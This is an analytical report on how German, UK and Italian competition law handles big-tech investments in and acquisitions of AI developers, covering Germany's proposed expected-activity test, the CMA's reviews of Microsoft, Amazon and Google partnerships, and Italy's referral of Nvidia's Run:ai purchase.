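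Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not reviewable in Germany because OpenAI was not significantly active there at the time of Microsoft's 2019 investment. The Federal Cartel Office thought that this investment and the accompanying agreements had probably given Microsoft competitively significant influence, which is enough under German law even without control in the EU sense. The price was also above the transaction-value threshold. The later investment rounds did not make the partnership reviewable. By the time ChatGPT had millions of German users, Microsoft had already had its influence for several years.

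The timing matters for all early investments in AI developers, because a cloud company can gain influence over a laboratory before the laboratory has a product or customers anywhere. Andreas Mundt, president of the Federal Cartel Office, said the office would look again if Microsoft increased its influence, but under the value test a further investment counts only if it substantially strengthens the link.

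The German government says the Bundeskartellamt could not examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or its hire-and-licence deal with Inflection because they did not meet the domestic-activity condition. It adds that deals like these often escape the EU rules as well, because the target lacks sales, the buyer does not gain control, or both. It argues that no authority in the world can review some of them, despite their economic importance.

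### Counting expected activity

The bill, which the government sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, on 14 August 2026, would take into account the target's expected activity in Germany. A deal above €400 million would need a filing if the target is significantly active there or is expected to become so.

| Condition in Germany | Current law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the companies combined | over €500 million | over €750 million |
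| German turnover of one company | over €50 million | over €75 million |
| And either: German turnover of a second company | over €17.5 million | over €20 million |
| Or: value of the deal | over €400 million | over €400 million |
| With: activity of the target in Germany | significant | significant, or expected to become significant |

The bill keeps the value threshold at €400 million, although some summaries describe it as increasing. The bill does raise the turnover thresholds, by 14% to 50%. Two of these also apply to the value test, so the increases could exempt a purchase by a younger AI company with, say, €60 million of German sales. They matter little for deals by the largest technology companies.

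The bill also settles the argument behind the Adobe rulings by giving the value threshold equal rank with the turnover test. Under current law, the value threshold applies only if the turnover test does not, and some lawyers concluded that it was a back-up for new markets. The German government argues that an innovative company with low sales can also threaten the leaders of a mature market.

The Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had proposed either dropping the condition on domestic activity or extending it to expected activity. The government chose to extend it.

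Under the explanatory notes, a reliable forecast in most cases reaches no further than two years ahead. It may extend further in exceptional cases, for example in industries with longer product development, but should not go beyond the three to five years that authorities often consider when assessing a merger's effects. A merely conceivable launch in Germany is not enough, and the expected effects must be noticeable. Useful evidence includes whether the company has brought similar products to Germany before. The government cites as a typical case digital products developed abroad but evidently meant for users worldwide.

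It is doubtful that a test based on forecasts of a company's activity in Germany would have caught the deal that prompted it, Microsoft's July 2019 investment in OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI was a research laboratory without a commercial product. It opened access to its models to a limited group of developers in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three years after the investment. Under a two-year forecast, officials would have had to predict in 2019 that OpenAI would be significantly active in Germany by mid-2021. The longest permitted forecast would have reached ChatGPT's release, but hardly anyone foresaw it.

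The bill would work better for a company that already has a product in one country and plans to launch it in others. Few AI developers fit this description, because they often release a model in many countries at once, and a developer with German users already meets the condition. The government expects only about two more cases a year, bringing the total to 32. For laboratories that raise billions for research but have no date for a product, an honest two-year forecast may show no activity in Germany.

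The German government points out that a wider filing duty would also let the Federal Cartel Office refer more deals to the European Commission. The expected launch of an AI product in Germany could then allow an EU review of a deal involving few sales in Europe. Austria's test would still depend on what the target does now, so the two countries would no longer apply the same condition.

### A two-week short notice

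Companies that have to file only because of the deal's value would have the quicker option of sending the Federal Cartel Office a short notice before making a full filing. The government calls this "Phase 0". One passage of the explanatory notes describes the notice as obligatory, but it is optional under the legal text and the rest of the notes.

The notice must name the companies and their groups, describe their business and give their sales. It must also list every current or expected activity in which the target competes with, supplies or buys from the buyer's group. The companies must explain the strategic and economic reasons for the deal, and can use internal documents such as board papers and valuations to do so. Unlike a full filing, the notice does not need to include market share estimates or a list of all the companies' shareholdings.

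The office then has two weeks to respond. If it does not, the deal counts as cleared. Otherwise it tells the companies, without giving reasons, that they must file in full, and they cannot challenge this decision in court. It should ask for a full filing unless it can clearly rule out an in-depth review. The companies may not complete the deal while they wait. A full filing starts the usual one-month first phase.

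This information suits AI deals fairly well. A list of expected activities could reveal that both companies are building similar models, and the board papers might show whether the buyer wanted the technology or wanted to keep it from a competitor. But officials have to rely on what the companies tell them, and the government concedes that two weeks are too short for a substantial investigation. Although false or incomplete statements are an offence, the office would first have to detect them.

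### What a filing costs

The bill includes a cost model, because German ministries have to estimate the burden of new rules. It values company time at €62.40 an hour, the average for highly qualified staff across all industries. The table adds the model's figures for outside lawyers, fees and the authority's own time.

| Per case | Short notice | Full first-phase filing | In-depth review |
|---|---|---|---|
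| Hours of company staff | 20 | 60 | 640 |
| Cost of those hours | €1,248 | €3,744 | €39,936 |
| Outside lawyers | €5,000 | €15,000 | €200,000 |
| Total for the company, before fees | €6,248 | €18,744 | €239,936 |
| Expected average fee under the bill | €1,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Working days at the Federal Cartel Office | 2 | 5 | 103 |

The government expects that 30 of the 32 deals a year that are notifiable only because of their price would need just a short notification. Those 30 notifications would cost companies €187,440, compared with €562,320 for full filings, and would take the authority 60 working days instead of 150.

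The other two deals would go on to a full filing. The government seems to have left out the cost of the notices that these companies would send first. With those included, the 32 deals would cost companies €237,424 a year, or about €119,000 for each of the two deals that the office selected for a full filing. If all 32 had to file in full, as under current law, the cost would be about €300,000 for each of those two deals. The government does not expect any of them to lead to an in-depth review.

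A forecast of two full filings in 32 may be too low, because the office should require one whenever it has doubts. But a short notice costs a third as much as a full filing, so companies save money on average by sending a notice first if the chance of then having to file in full is below two-thirds. A buyer who expects the office to have doubts would do better to skip the notice and save up to two weeks.

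Most of the savings for the economy come from the higher turnover thresholds. The government expects these to remove about 120 filings a year, one of which would have led to an in-depth review, and to save companies about €2.47 million. The short notice saves another €0.34 million. The total of €2.8 million is small compared with the value of the deals, and higher official fees would offset about €0.5 million of it.

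All these figures are rough averages. The 60 hours for a full filing is between the estimates for the old and new American forms. Legal costs vary enormously, as the government admits, and would probably be far above average for a deal between two large AI companies. The model also leaves out the cost of waiting.

Many buyers who are unsure whether a target will be active in Germany may send a notice just in case, so the number could be far higher than 32. However, it would take about 450 extra notices a year to cancel out the €2.8 million saved. Even 100 extra notices would cost companies only about €625,000 and take up 200 working days at the office, roughly one official's year.

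### Objections and the bill's progress

The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, considers the rise in the turnover thresholds too modest and objects that the wider transaction-value threshold creates new uncertainties (*12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*). GDV's *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft*, the insurers' response to the earlier ministry draft, particularly welcomes the higher turnover thresholds.

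The government replied that a higher second turnover threshold could let harmful mergers in regional markets escape review. Parliament had already raised that threshold from €5 million to €17.5 million in 2021, so the bill increases it by only about 14%.

The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer. A company can look up its sales, but it has to guess whether a start-up will be significantly active in Germany two years from now. If it guesses wrong and closes the deal without filing, the contracts are invalid under German law. The EU's highest court accepted a similar objection in *Illumina*.

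The German Federal Bar, BRAK (2026), supports the aim of making the law more efficient and certain, but warns that some of the planned rules could noticeably worsen companies' position and make planning harder. The points it examines include the value threshold and the notice procedure.

The short notice is the government's best answer for buyers who cannot tell whether the target will be active enough. They can pay about €6,000, wait two weeks and, if the deal is harmless, have legal certainty. The Federal Cartel Office would also have to publish statistics on the notices and, by the end of July 2027, revise its guidance to explain which forecasts count. But the law would take effect the day after its publication, so companies might have to make these forecasts without the new guidance for some months.

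Founders want to keep their companies easy to sell. The Startup-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026) welcomes the general direction of the ministry's draft. The government argues that buyers of German start-ups have generally had to file since 2017 if the price is above €400 million, and that it knows of no sale that failed because of this duty. This evidence is thin, since a founder whose buyer lost interest would have had no reason to tell the government, but a filing duty on about 30 deals a year is unlikely to have changed much.

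The economics ministry published its draft of the bill on 4 June 2026, according to Heuking's *Overview of the Draft Bill for the 12th GWB Amendment* (2026), and the government's version followed in July. The government marked the bill as especially urgent because it wanted the bill's rules on reporting petrol prices in force soon, not because of the merger provisions.

The opposition Greens put forward their own motion on the reform in early October, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht* (2026). Experts disagreed about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on 14 October, according to Jeglinski's *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (2026), and no final vote had been reported by mid-November. Until the law changes, a target's expected future activity in Germany does not by itself create a duty to file, and companies have to rely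 on the Federal Court of Justice's interpretation of what counts as current activity.

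## UK review of AI partnerships without a duty to file

Most companies in the United Kingdom never have to file a deal, whereas companies in Germany have to judge for themselves whether a deal needs a filing. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) searches for deals itself and can call in those that might harm competition, even after they have closed. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined five arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers. It blocked none of them, but its published decisions contain terms that the companies had kept private.

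### Three size tests and "material influence"

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies may complete a deal without telling the CMA or waiting for clearance. Global Law Experts (2026), a legal directory, reported in May that this had not changed. The main limit on the CMA is time. According to its guide *Mergers* (2025), the CMA normally has four months to open an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, starting when the deal closes or when the main facts become known, whichever is later.

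The CMA can review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common ownership or control and meets one of three size tests. The table lists the tests that have applied since January 2025.

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Turnover | The target has more than £100 million of UK turnover (£70 million before 2025) |
| Share of supply | The companies supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, the deal increases their combined UK share, and that share is at least 25% |
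| Hybrid | One company has a UK share of at least 33% and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some activity in the UK |

If neither company has more than £10 million of UK turnover, a "safe harbour" exempts the deal. None of the tests considers the price.

The share-of-supply test gave the CMA jurisdiction in more than three-quarters of the cases it formally investigated over three years, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. The test is flexible because the CMA chooses both the category of goods or services and the unit of measurement, and the category need not be a real economic market. When the drug maker Roche bought Spark Therapeutics in 2019, Spark had no UK sales, so the CMA counted the two companies' UK staff working on haemophilia treatments. In *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers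 and markets regimes*, the law firm CMS cites that case as an example of very broad interpretation.

The definition of control is broad too. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without deciding it. Above it are de facto control, where the buyer can determine the policy in practice, and full legal control. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) explains that a stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and that a smaller stake can do so when combined with other factors, such as a board seat. The CMA also considers supply contracts and loans, which matters for AI developers that depend on one cloud company.

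### How the CMA finds deals

The CMA's mergers intelligence function looks for deals that nobody has notified. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, its committee meets every week, and companies can send it a confidential briefing paper of up to five pages. The unit may then ask questions, call the deal in or say that it has no further questions. *UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), a presentation by the CMA's senior director for mergers, gives the caseload for each financial year.

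| Year to March | Deals screened | Briefing papers | Deals called in | Formal first-phase decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 650 | 39 | 13 | 63 |
| 2020 | over 750 | 64 | 15 | 62 |
| 2022 | over 800 | 174 | 14 | 55 |
| 2024 | 901 | 185 | 22 | 54 |
| 2025 | 1,018 | 187 | 17 | 41 |
| 2026 | 902 | 217 | 14 | 32 |

In the latest year the CMA called in about 1.6% of the deals it screened. It learned of at least 685 deals without a briefing paper. Of the 115 deals it called in during the eight years to March 2025, 37 raised competition concerns after the first investigation. That share is high, but the CMA had already set aside about 98% of the deals it looked at.

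Call-ins have become rarer, and companies increasingly prefer the briefing paper to a formal notification. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* counts nine called-in deals among the 32 formal decisions in the year to March 2026, compared with 26 of 41 the year before. These figures differ from O'Carroll's because Macfarlanes counts cases by the date of the CMA's decision and O'Carroll by the date of the call-in.

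These numbers can't be used to calculate a miss rate because the UK has no full list of deals. The AI cases do show that the unit can react quickly. It asked for information about Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral three days after Microsoft announced it on 26 February 2024.

### Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own language models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly, emotionally aware companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The CMA found that almost the whole team had moved.

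The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements around the hiring. Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the recruitment. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the engineers it had just hired to help Inflection's new staff. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The CMA removed the sums from the published text, but Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million in total for the licence and the waiver.

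Microsoft argued that it had only hired people on an open labour market. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no minimum number had to accept. Microsoft said it took the licence so that the new staff could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property, and could license its models to anyone. Microsoft said it had not wanted to buy Inflection because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot.

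UK law distinguishes an "enterprise", meaning the activities of a business or part of them, from "bare assets" such as equipment. The UK Supreme Court explained the difference in a 2015 case about the ferry company SeaFrance. A company that buys machines and hires workers separately is only expanding, even if they come from a competitor. It acquires an enterprise if it takes over a combination of assets that already worked together and gains something from that combination that it could not have bought piece by piece.

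The CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, not just hired individual staff. AI models go out of date quickly, and code is worth little without people who can keep developing it, so the CMA treated the development team as the core of any AI business. Hiring as many engineers one by one would not have given Microsoft a group with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, ready to start at once. The CMA concluded from internal documents, most of them redacted in the published version, that the team had continued its consumer AI work inside Microsoft.

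The CMA held that the team and its know-how alone would have been an enterprise. The licence strengthened that conclusion, which did not depend on the computing clusters. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had never considered a hiring deal of this kind.

The Microsoft-Inflection deal still had to pass a size test. Inflection's UK sales were too low for the turnover test, and a free chatbot such as Inflection's Pi has no sales to compare. The CMA instead measured shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, using data from the web analytics company SimilarWeb. Microsoft's share, including Pi, was between 60% and 70%. Pi contributed between 0% and 5%, and any increase in share is enough to meet the share test.

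The CMA reached that share by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered Microsoft to have had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Without ChatGPT, the combined share might well have been below 25%. The data also left out visits through apps and some smaller chatbots. The CMA accepted these gaps because the test only decides whether it may review a deal.

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and had not kept attracting more. Competitors did not see its emotional skills as a threat and could have copied them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA asked preferred its model to more established ones. The CMA considered the loss of Inflection as a competitor. It did not separately examine how the extra talent would affect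 Microsoft's position in AI, which a government tracking concentrated capability would also want to know.

### The same deal under other laws

Only the UK reviewed the Inflection deal on its merits.

| Jurisdiction | Did the deal count as a merger? | What decided the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, the team was an enterprise | Pi added to a share of supply above 25% | Review and clearance |
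| EU | Yes, in the Commission's view | Turnover below the thresholds, and no valid referral | No review |
| Germany | Yes, in the authority's view | Price above €400 million, but too little activity in Germany | No review |
| United States | Not a reportable one | Hiring and a non-exclusive licence need no filing | No filing, and no public outcome from a reported FTC inquiry |

The three European authorities agreed that Microsoft had in substance taken over a business. The *Illumina* judgment ended the attempt to refer the deal to the Commission, and the domestic-activity test ruled out a German review. The UK test was easier to meet because it measured Inflection's presence by the use of its product, Pi, and required only that Pi add to an already large share.

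The press reported in June 2024 that the US FTC was asking whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid a filing. The agency has not announced any action over it. If the CMA was right about Pi, the other authorities lost little by not reviewing the deal, but they could not have known that beforehand.

### Four partnerships and what each turned on

The other four cases concerned investments and supply contracts that left the developer independent, at least on paper.

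| Arrangement | CMA invited comments | Decision | Days | Reason the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 24 April 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 23 | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 156 | No size test met |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 30 July 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 112 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 5 March 2025 | 453 | Influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

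By the same measure, the Inflection case took 133 days. The statutory limit for a first-phase investigation is 40 working days, but that period starts only when the CMA formally launches the inquiry. The CMA launched the Mistral and OpenAI inquiries one day before deciding them, so the statutory limit did little to speed up either case.

Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral through bonds that could convert into less than 1% of its shares. Mistral also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its models there. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that such contracts could give a cloud company material influence only if the developer depended on it, for example because the contract was exclusive or restricted how the developer could sell its technology. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere and sold its models through several other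 channels.

**Amazon and Anthropic.** Amazon had invested $4 billion in convertible notes and become Anthropic's main cloud provider. The CMA found that the partnership met no size test, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not have a combined share of 25% under any description of goods or services. CCIA (2024) had argued this beforehand, noting that the CMA itself had counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) therefore leaves open whether Amazon had material influence.

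Amazon's partnership with Anthropic would probably meet a size test now. The hybrid test took effect three months after the CMA's decision and does not require the companies to compete with each other. Amazon is one of the two largest cloud providers in the UK, and Anthropic is active there. Anthropic's revenue has also grown enough that it probably meets the turnover test. But the four-month limit for reviewing the original investment has passed, so the CMA would need a new deal or an increase in Amazon's level of control to open a review.

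**Alphabet and Anthropic.** Google, which Alphabet owns, held non-voting shares and convertible notes in Anthropic, supplied it with computing capacity and distributed its models. Google had no board seat, and its supply and distribution contracts were not exclusive. It could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA found that these ties together did not give Google material influence over Anthropic.

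Google obtained those consultation rights in a private side letter first signed in October 2022. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the agency learned of them 18 months later, on 18 April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, although Google's investment itself was public. A unit that relies on announcements and press reports can find a deal without knowing the terms that determine whether it matters.

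**Microsoft and OpenAI.** This was the most important of the four cases, and the CMA had missed its main chance to investigate it. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the CMA's intelligence unit saw no reason to investigate because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the unit a briefing note about its further $10 billion investment. The CMA again took no action, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new terms did not change this.

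The CMA opened its case on Microsoft and OpenAI only after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he returned to OpenAI within days. The four-month limit for acting on the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had expired, so the CMA could act only if that influence had since increased to de facto control.

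The time limit gave Microsoft a reason to acknowledge that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, because influence that old was beyond review. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even this level of influence, but later told the CMA that Microsoft had leverage over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) finds a "high level of material influence" but no control. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and could put pressure on OpenAI through the computing it supplied and its licence to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had campaigned for his return. OpenAI had also raised money from other investors. In January 2025, while the case was open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's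 computing, and the CMA gave this particular weight.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI may have changed some terms partly in response to the investigation. If so, the investigation may have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without a formal order. But OpenAI needed far more computing capacity than Microsoft was supplying, which is at least as likely to explain the changes.

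Critics attributed the CMA's decision to political pressure. It came weeks after the government had replaced the regulator's chair and told regulators to focus on growth. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called it a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Whether or not there was such pressure, the published reasoning is consistent with the law as it stood. The CMA also stated that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean it had found no competition concerns.

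### What the public learned

The decisions gave the public a description of each partnership by an authority that had read the contracts. They revealed, for instance, that Microsoft had a right to appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit parent from 2019 until the 2023 agreements but never used it, and confirmed that OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Microsoft's cloud. Merger filings stay confidential in most countries, so a filing duty alone would not have made these details public.

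The CMA redacted most of the financial figures, many contract rights and nearly all quotations from internal documents in its published decisions. The full decision on Amazon and Anthropic redacts one of Amazon's rights, but the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes it. If another company tried to take control of Anthropic, Amazon would hear of it first and have time to make a counteroffer. This right could discourage other buyers, but turnover and value thresholds do not detect terms like it.

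### Mandatory reports from designated firms

The largest digital companies do have to report some deals. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has entrenched power in a digital activity in the UK. Such a firm must report a deal before completing it if the price is at least £25 million, the target is active in the UK, and the firm's shares or votes in the target reach 15%, or pass 25% or 50%. Once the CMA has accepted the report, the firm must wait five working days so that the CMA can decide whether to call the deal in.

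Unlike Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, this duty covers minority stakes that bring no control, and it imposes a short waiting period. By the end of 2025, it applied only to Google, which the CMA had designated for search and its mobile platform, and Apple, designated for its mobile platform. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were not subject to it.

The duty would also not cover much of what Google has done in AI. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is below the lowest reporting threshold of 15%. Its deals with Character.AI and Windsurf involved no shares, so a firm with strategic market status could make similar deals without reporting them. The CMA would again have to learn of such a deal from the press and argue, as with Inflection, that the team counted as an enterprise.

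### Flexibility, uncertainty and the 2026 proposals

Businesses complain more about not knowing which deals the CMA can review than about the number of cases. Latham & Watkins' *UK government consults on significant legislative changes to merger control regime* (2026) says that the CMA has intervened where companies may legitimately have expected it to have no jurisdiction. Willkie adds that investors buying a small stake can rarely be sure whether the CMA can review the deal. An investor in an AI developer has to guess which services the CMA will group together, how it will measure them, and whether it will count a cloud contract as influence.

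The practical risk appears small for most companies. Over nine years they sent the CMA's mergers intelligence unit more than 1,100 briefing papers, and the CMA called in only seven deals after telling the companies it had no further questions. A five-page briefing paper is also much less work than the filings that Germany or the United States require. The burden falls on the few companies with unusual and important deals. Microsoft and OpenAI spent 15 months under scrutiny, answering repeated demands for documents, before the CMA decided that it had no power to act.

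Numerical tests do not remove all doubt. When the data company Kpler bought the satellite-tracking business Spire, the CMA at first understood that Kpler's UK turnover was above £10 million. It later accepted that the turnover was not above that threshold, and the case ended because the safe harbour applied. The CMA cleared another company's purchase of a similar supplier in the same market after a full first-phase review.

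In January 2026 the government proposed to limit the CMA's discretion, according to Osborne Clarke (2026). Parliament would set closed lists of criteria for both share of supply and material influence. Paul, Weiss lists the share-of-supply criteria as value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers employed. The CMA could therefore still count staff, as it did with Roche, but counting website visits would be easier to challenge. The CMA could argue that visits measure the quantity of a chatbot's service, but a company in Microsoft's position would dispute this, and a free product has little else to measure.

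The list of factors for material influence matters even more for AI. If it covered only shares, votes and board seats, the CMA could no longer rely on a developer's dependence on one supplier of computing, which was central to its finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI. Including supply contracts could make the law clearer while still letting the CMA review such partnerships.

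According to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*, the changes are likely to make jurisdiction more predictable but do little to reduce the risk of intervention. The government also wants to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth cases with committees of the CMA's board, which Osborne Clarke says raises concerns about independence. The government promised legislation "as soon as Parliamentary time allows", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. By mid-May 2026, both tests were still as broad as in the AI cases.

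## Italy's call-in of Nvidia and Run:ai

Unlike the United Kingdom, Italy requires companies to file deals above certain turnover thresholds. Since August 2022, its competition authority (AGCM) has also been able to call in deals below them. Under *Illumina*, a country must have jurisdiction over a deal before referring it to the European Commission, and a call-in power can provide that jurisdiction. AGCM was the first authority to test this, when it referred Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software start-up Run:ai for about $700 million. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2024, but Nvidia went to court to argue that the Commission should not have reviewed it.

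### When AGCM can demand a filing

Companies must file a deal in Italy if their combined Italian turnover exceeds €582 million and at least two of them have more than €35 million each. AGCM set these figures in March 2025 and adjusts them every year. For deals that fail this test, AGCM's *Notice on the Enforcement of Article 16(1-bis) of Law 287* (2024) lists three conditions for a call-in:

- The deal meets one of the two turnover thresholds, or the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion.
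- AGCM sees concrete risks to competition in Italy or a substantial part of it, taking into account any harm to small companies with innovative strategies.
- No more than six months have passed since the deal closed.

A large technology company meets the turnover condition with any purchase, whatever the target's sales or the price, because its worldwide sales exceed €5 billion. But AGCM could not step in if two young AI companies with few sales merged. The power also covers only concentrations, so a minority stake without control falls outside it, as it does under the EU rules.

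For the largest buyers, then, the real limit is that there must be a concrete risk. AGCM looks at whether the target is a start-up with strong potential, an important innovator or a supplier of key inputs to other industries, and it may consider whether the price is high relative to the target's sales. If none of the companies has turnover in Italy, AGCM looks for another link, such as Italian users of a free service, a laboratory in Italy or a plan to enter the Italian market. German law has a similar test of a target's local activity, but companies must apply it correctly before closing, whereas in Italy they can wait for AGCM to ask.

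Once AGCM demands a filing, the companies have 30 days to submit it, unless they obtain an extension, and face fines if they miss the deadline. AGCM can then review the deal itself or refer it to the Commission.

### How the deal reached Brussels

Run:ai's software divides a customer's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, among different jobs so that fewer sit idle. Nvidia and Run:ai had worked together since 2020. Nvidia announced the purchase in April 2024, saying the combination would support products from many other suppliers, according to Silicon Republic's *EU investigates Nvidia acquisition of Run:ai over competition risk*.

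Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal was far below the EU turnover thresholds. It reportedly triggered no mandatory filing in any member state either, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The price was well above the German and Austrian value thresholds, so Run:ai probably did too little business in those countries to require a filing there.

AGCM has not explained how it came to look at this deal. In 2024 it examined seven deals below its thresholds. Companies notified three voluntarily, and AGCM demanded filings for the other four after complaints from competitors or through its own monitoring of mergers. Nvidia filed on demand, so its deal was one of those four. The purchase had been public for months, and Nvidia was by then a closely watched company.

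On 30 September 2024, less than four weeks after the *Illumina* judgment, AGCM asked the Commission to review the deal under Article 22. The Commission agreed on 31 October, finding that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly in the markets where the two companies were active (ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024)). From then on, Nvidia could not close the deal without clearance. It filed with the Commission on 15 November.

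### Why the Commission cleared it

The two companies did not compete, so the risk lay in the connection between chips and the software that manages them. A coalition of nine civil society organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Article 19, urged the Commission to open a full investigation. In *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), the coalition estimated Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 88%. It feared that Nvidia might keep Run:ai's software from rival chip makers such as AMD and Intel, or from cloud companies designing their own chips. It also feared that Nvidia might sell chips and software as a package that no rival could match, as it said Nvidia already did with CUDA, its programming toolkit. Nvidia had promised to make Run:ai's software open source, but the coalition replied that an open licence can still forbid competing uses and that Nvidia could close the software again later.

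The Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December, the last day of its 25-working-day first phase. It found that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in GPUs for data centres. But widely used tools keep those chips compatible with other companies' management software, as Run:ai's competitors confirmed, so Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to shut out rival software. Run:ai had no significant position, and customers could switch to comparable products or write their own, according to the Commission's announcement in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

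The testimony of Run:ai's competitors is strong evidence on the first point, because they were the ones who stood to lose. The second point rests on the market as it was in 2024, whereas the coalition worried about what Nvidia could build later. Open Markets Institute, one of the nine organisations, repeated in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* that the purchase would reinforce Nvidia's dominance.

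An article on the Wolters Kluwer blog pointed out that customers who use chips more efficiently need fewer of them, which could also have given Nvidia a reason to shelve the software. Run:ai's weak position reasonably answers this concern too, since customers could get the same savings elsewhere.

Clearance took about eight months from the announcement. The US Justice Department was examining the purchase at the same time, so Italy's intervention may not have caused much of that delay. The case also left officials with a public finding that Nvidia probably dominates the market for data-centre GPUs.

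### Nvidia's case against the referral

On 10 January 2025, three weeks after the Commission cleared the deal, Nvidia asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request. The deal is not at risk, so Nvidia presumably has future purchases in mind. It has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose revenue is probably too small to meet the EU thresholds.

*Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises Nvidia's two pleas. The first is that the Commission misread Article 22 and went against *Illumina* by accepting a deal for review based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". Nvidia argues that this breaches legal certainty, proportionality and equal treatment, and upsets the balance between the EU institutions.

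Both sides can rely on *Illumina*. Italy, unlike France in that case, had the power to review the deal. But the Court of Justice also wanted companies to be able to work out "easily and quickly" which authority to approach, and a discretionary power does not let them do that. The case did not involve call-in powers, and the judges left the point open. Nvidia could have known in advance that its size exposed any purchase to an Italian call-in, but not whether AGCM would use the power. The first plea depends on how much that uncertainty matters.

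Nvidia's second plea is that Italy's request came too late. Under Article 22, a country has 15 working days from the filing or, if none is required, from the day the deal was "made known" to it. Italy made its request on 30 September, so it was in time only if the period started no earlier than about 9 September. That condition is met if the period started with a filing Nvidia made after that date. The request is harder to defend if the period started when AGCM knew enough to suspect a risk, because AGCM had to reach that view before it could demand a filing. Companies then have 30 days to file, which is longer than 15 working days, so on that reading a national authority would usually have to refer a deal before receiving the filing it asked for.

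Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, intervened for Nvidia. Norway and eight EU countries, including Italy, France and the Netherlands, intervened for the Commission (Boyce and Crofts, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*, 2025). The court scheduled a two-day hearing for 11 and 12 March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to widen its powers (MLex, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*).

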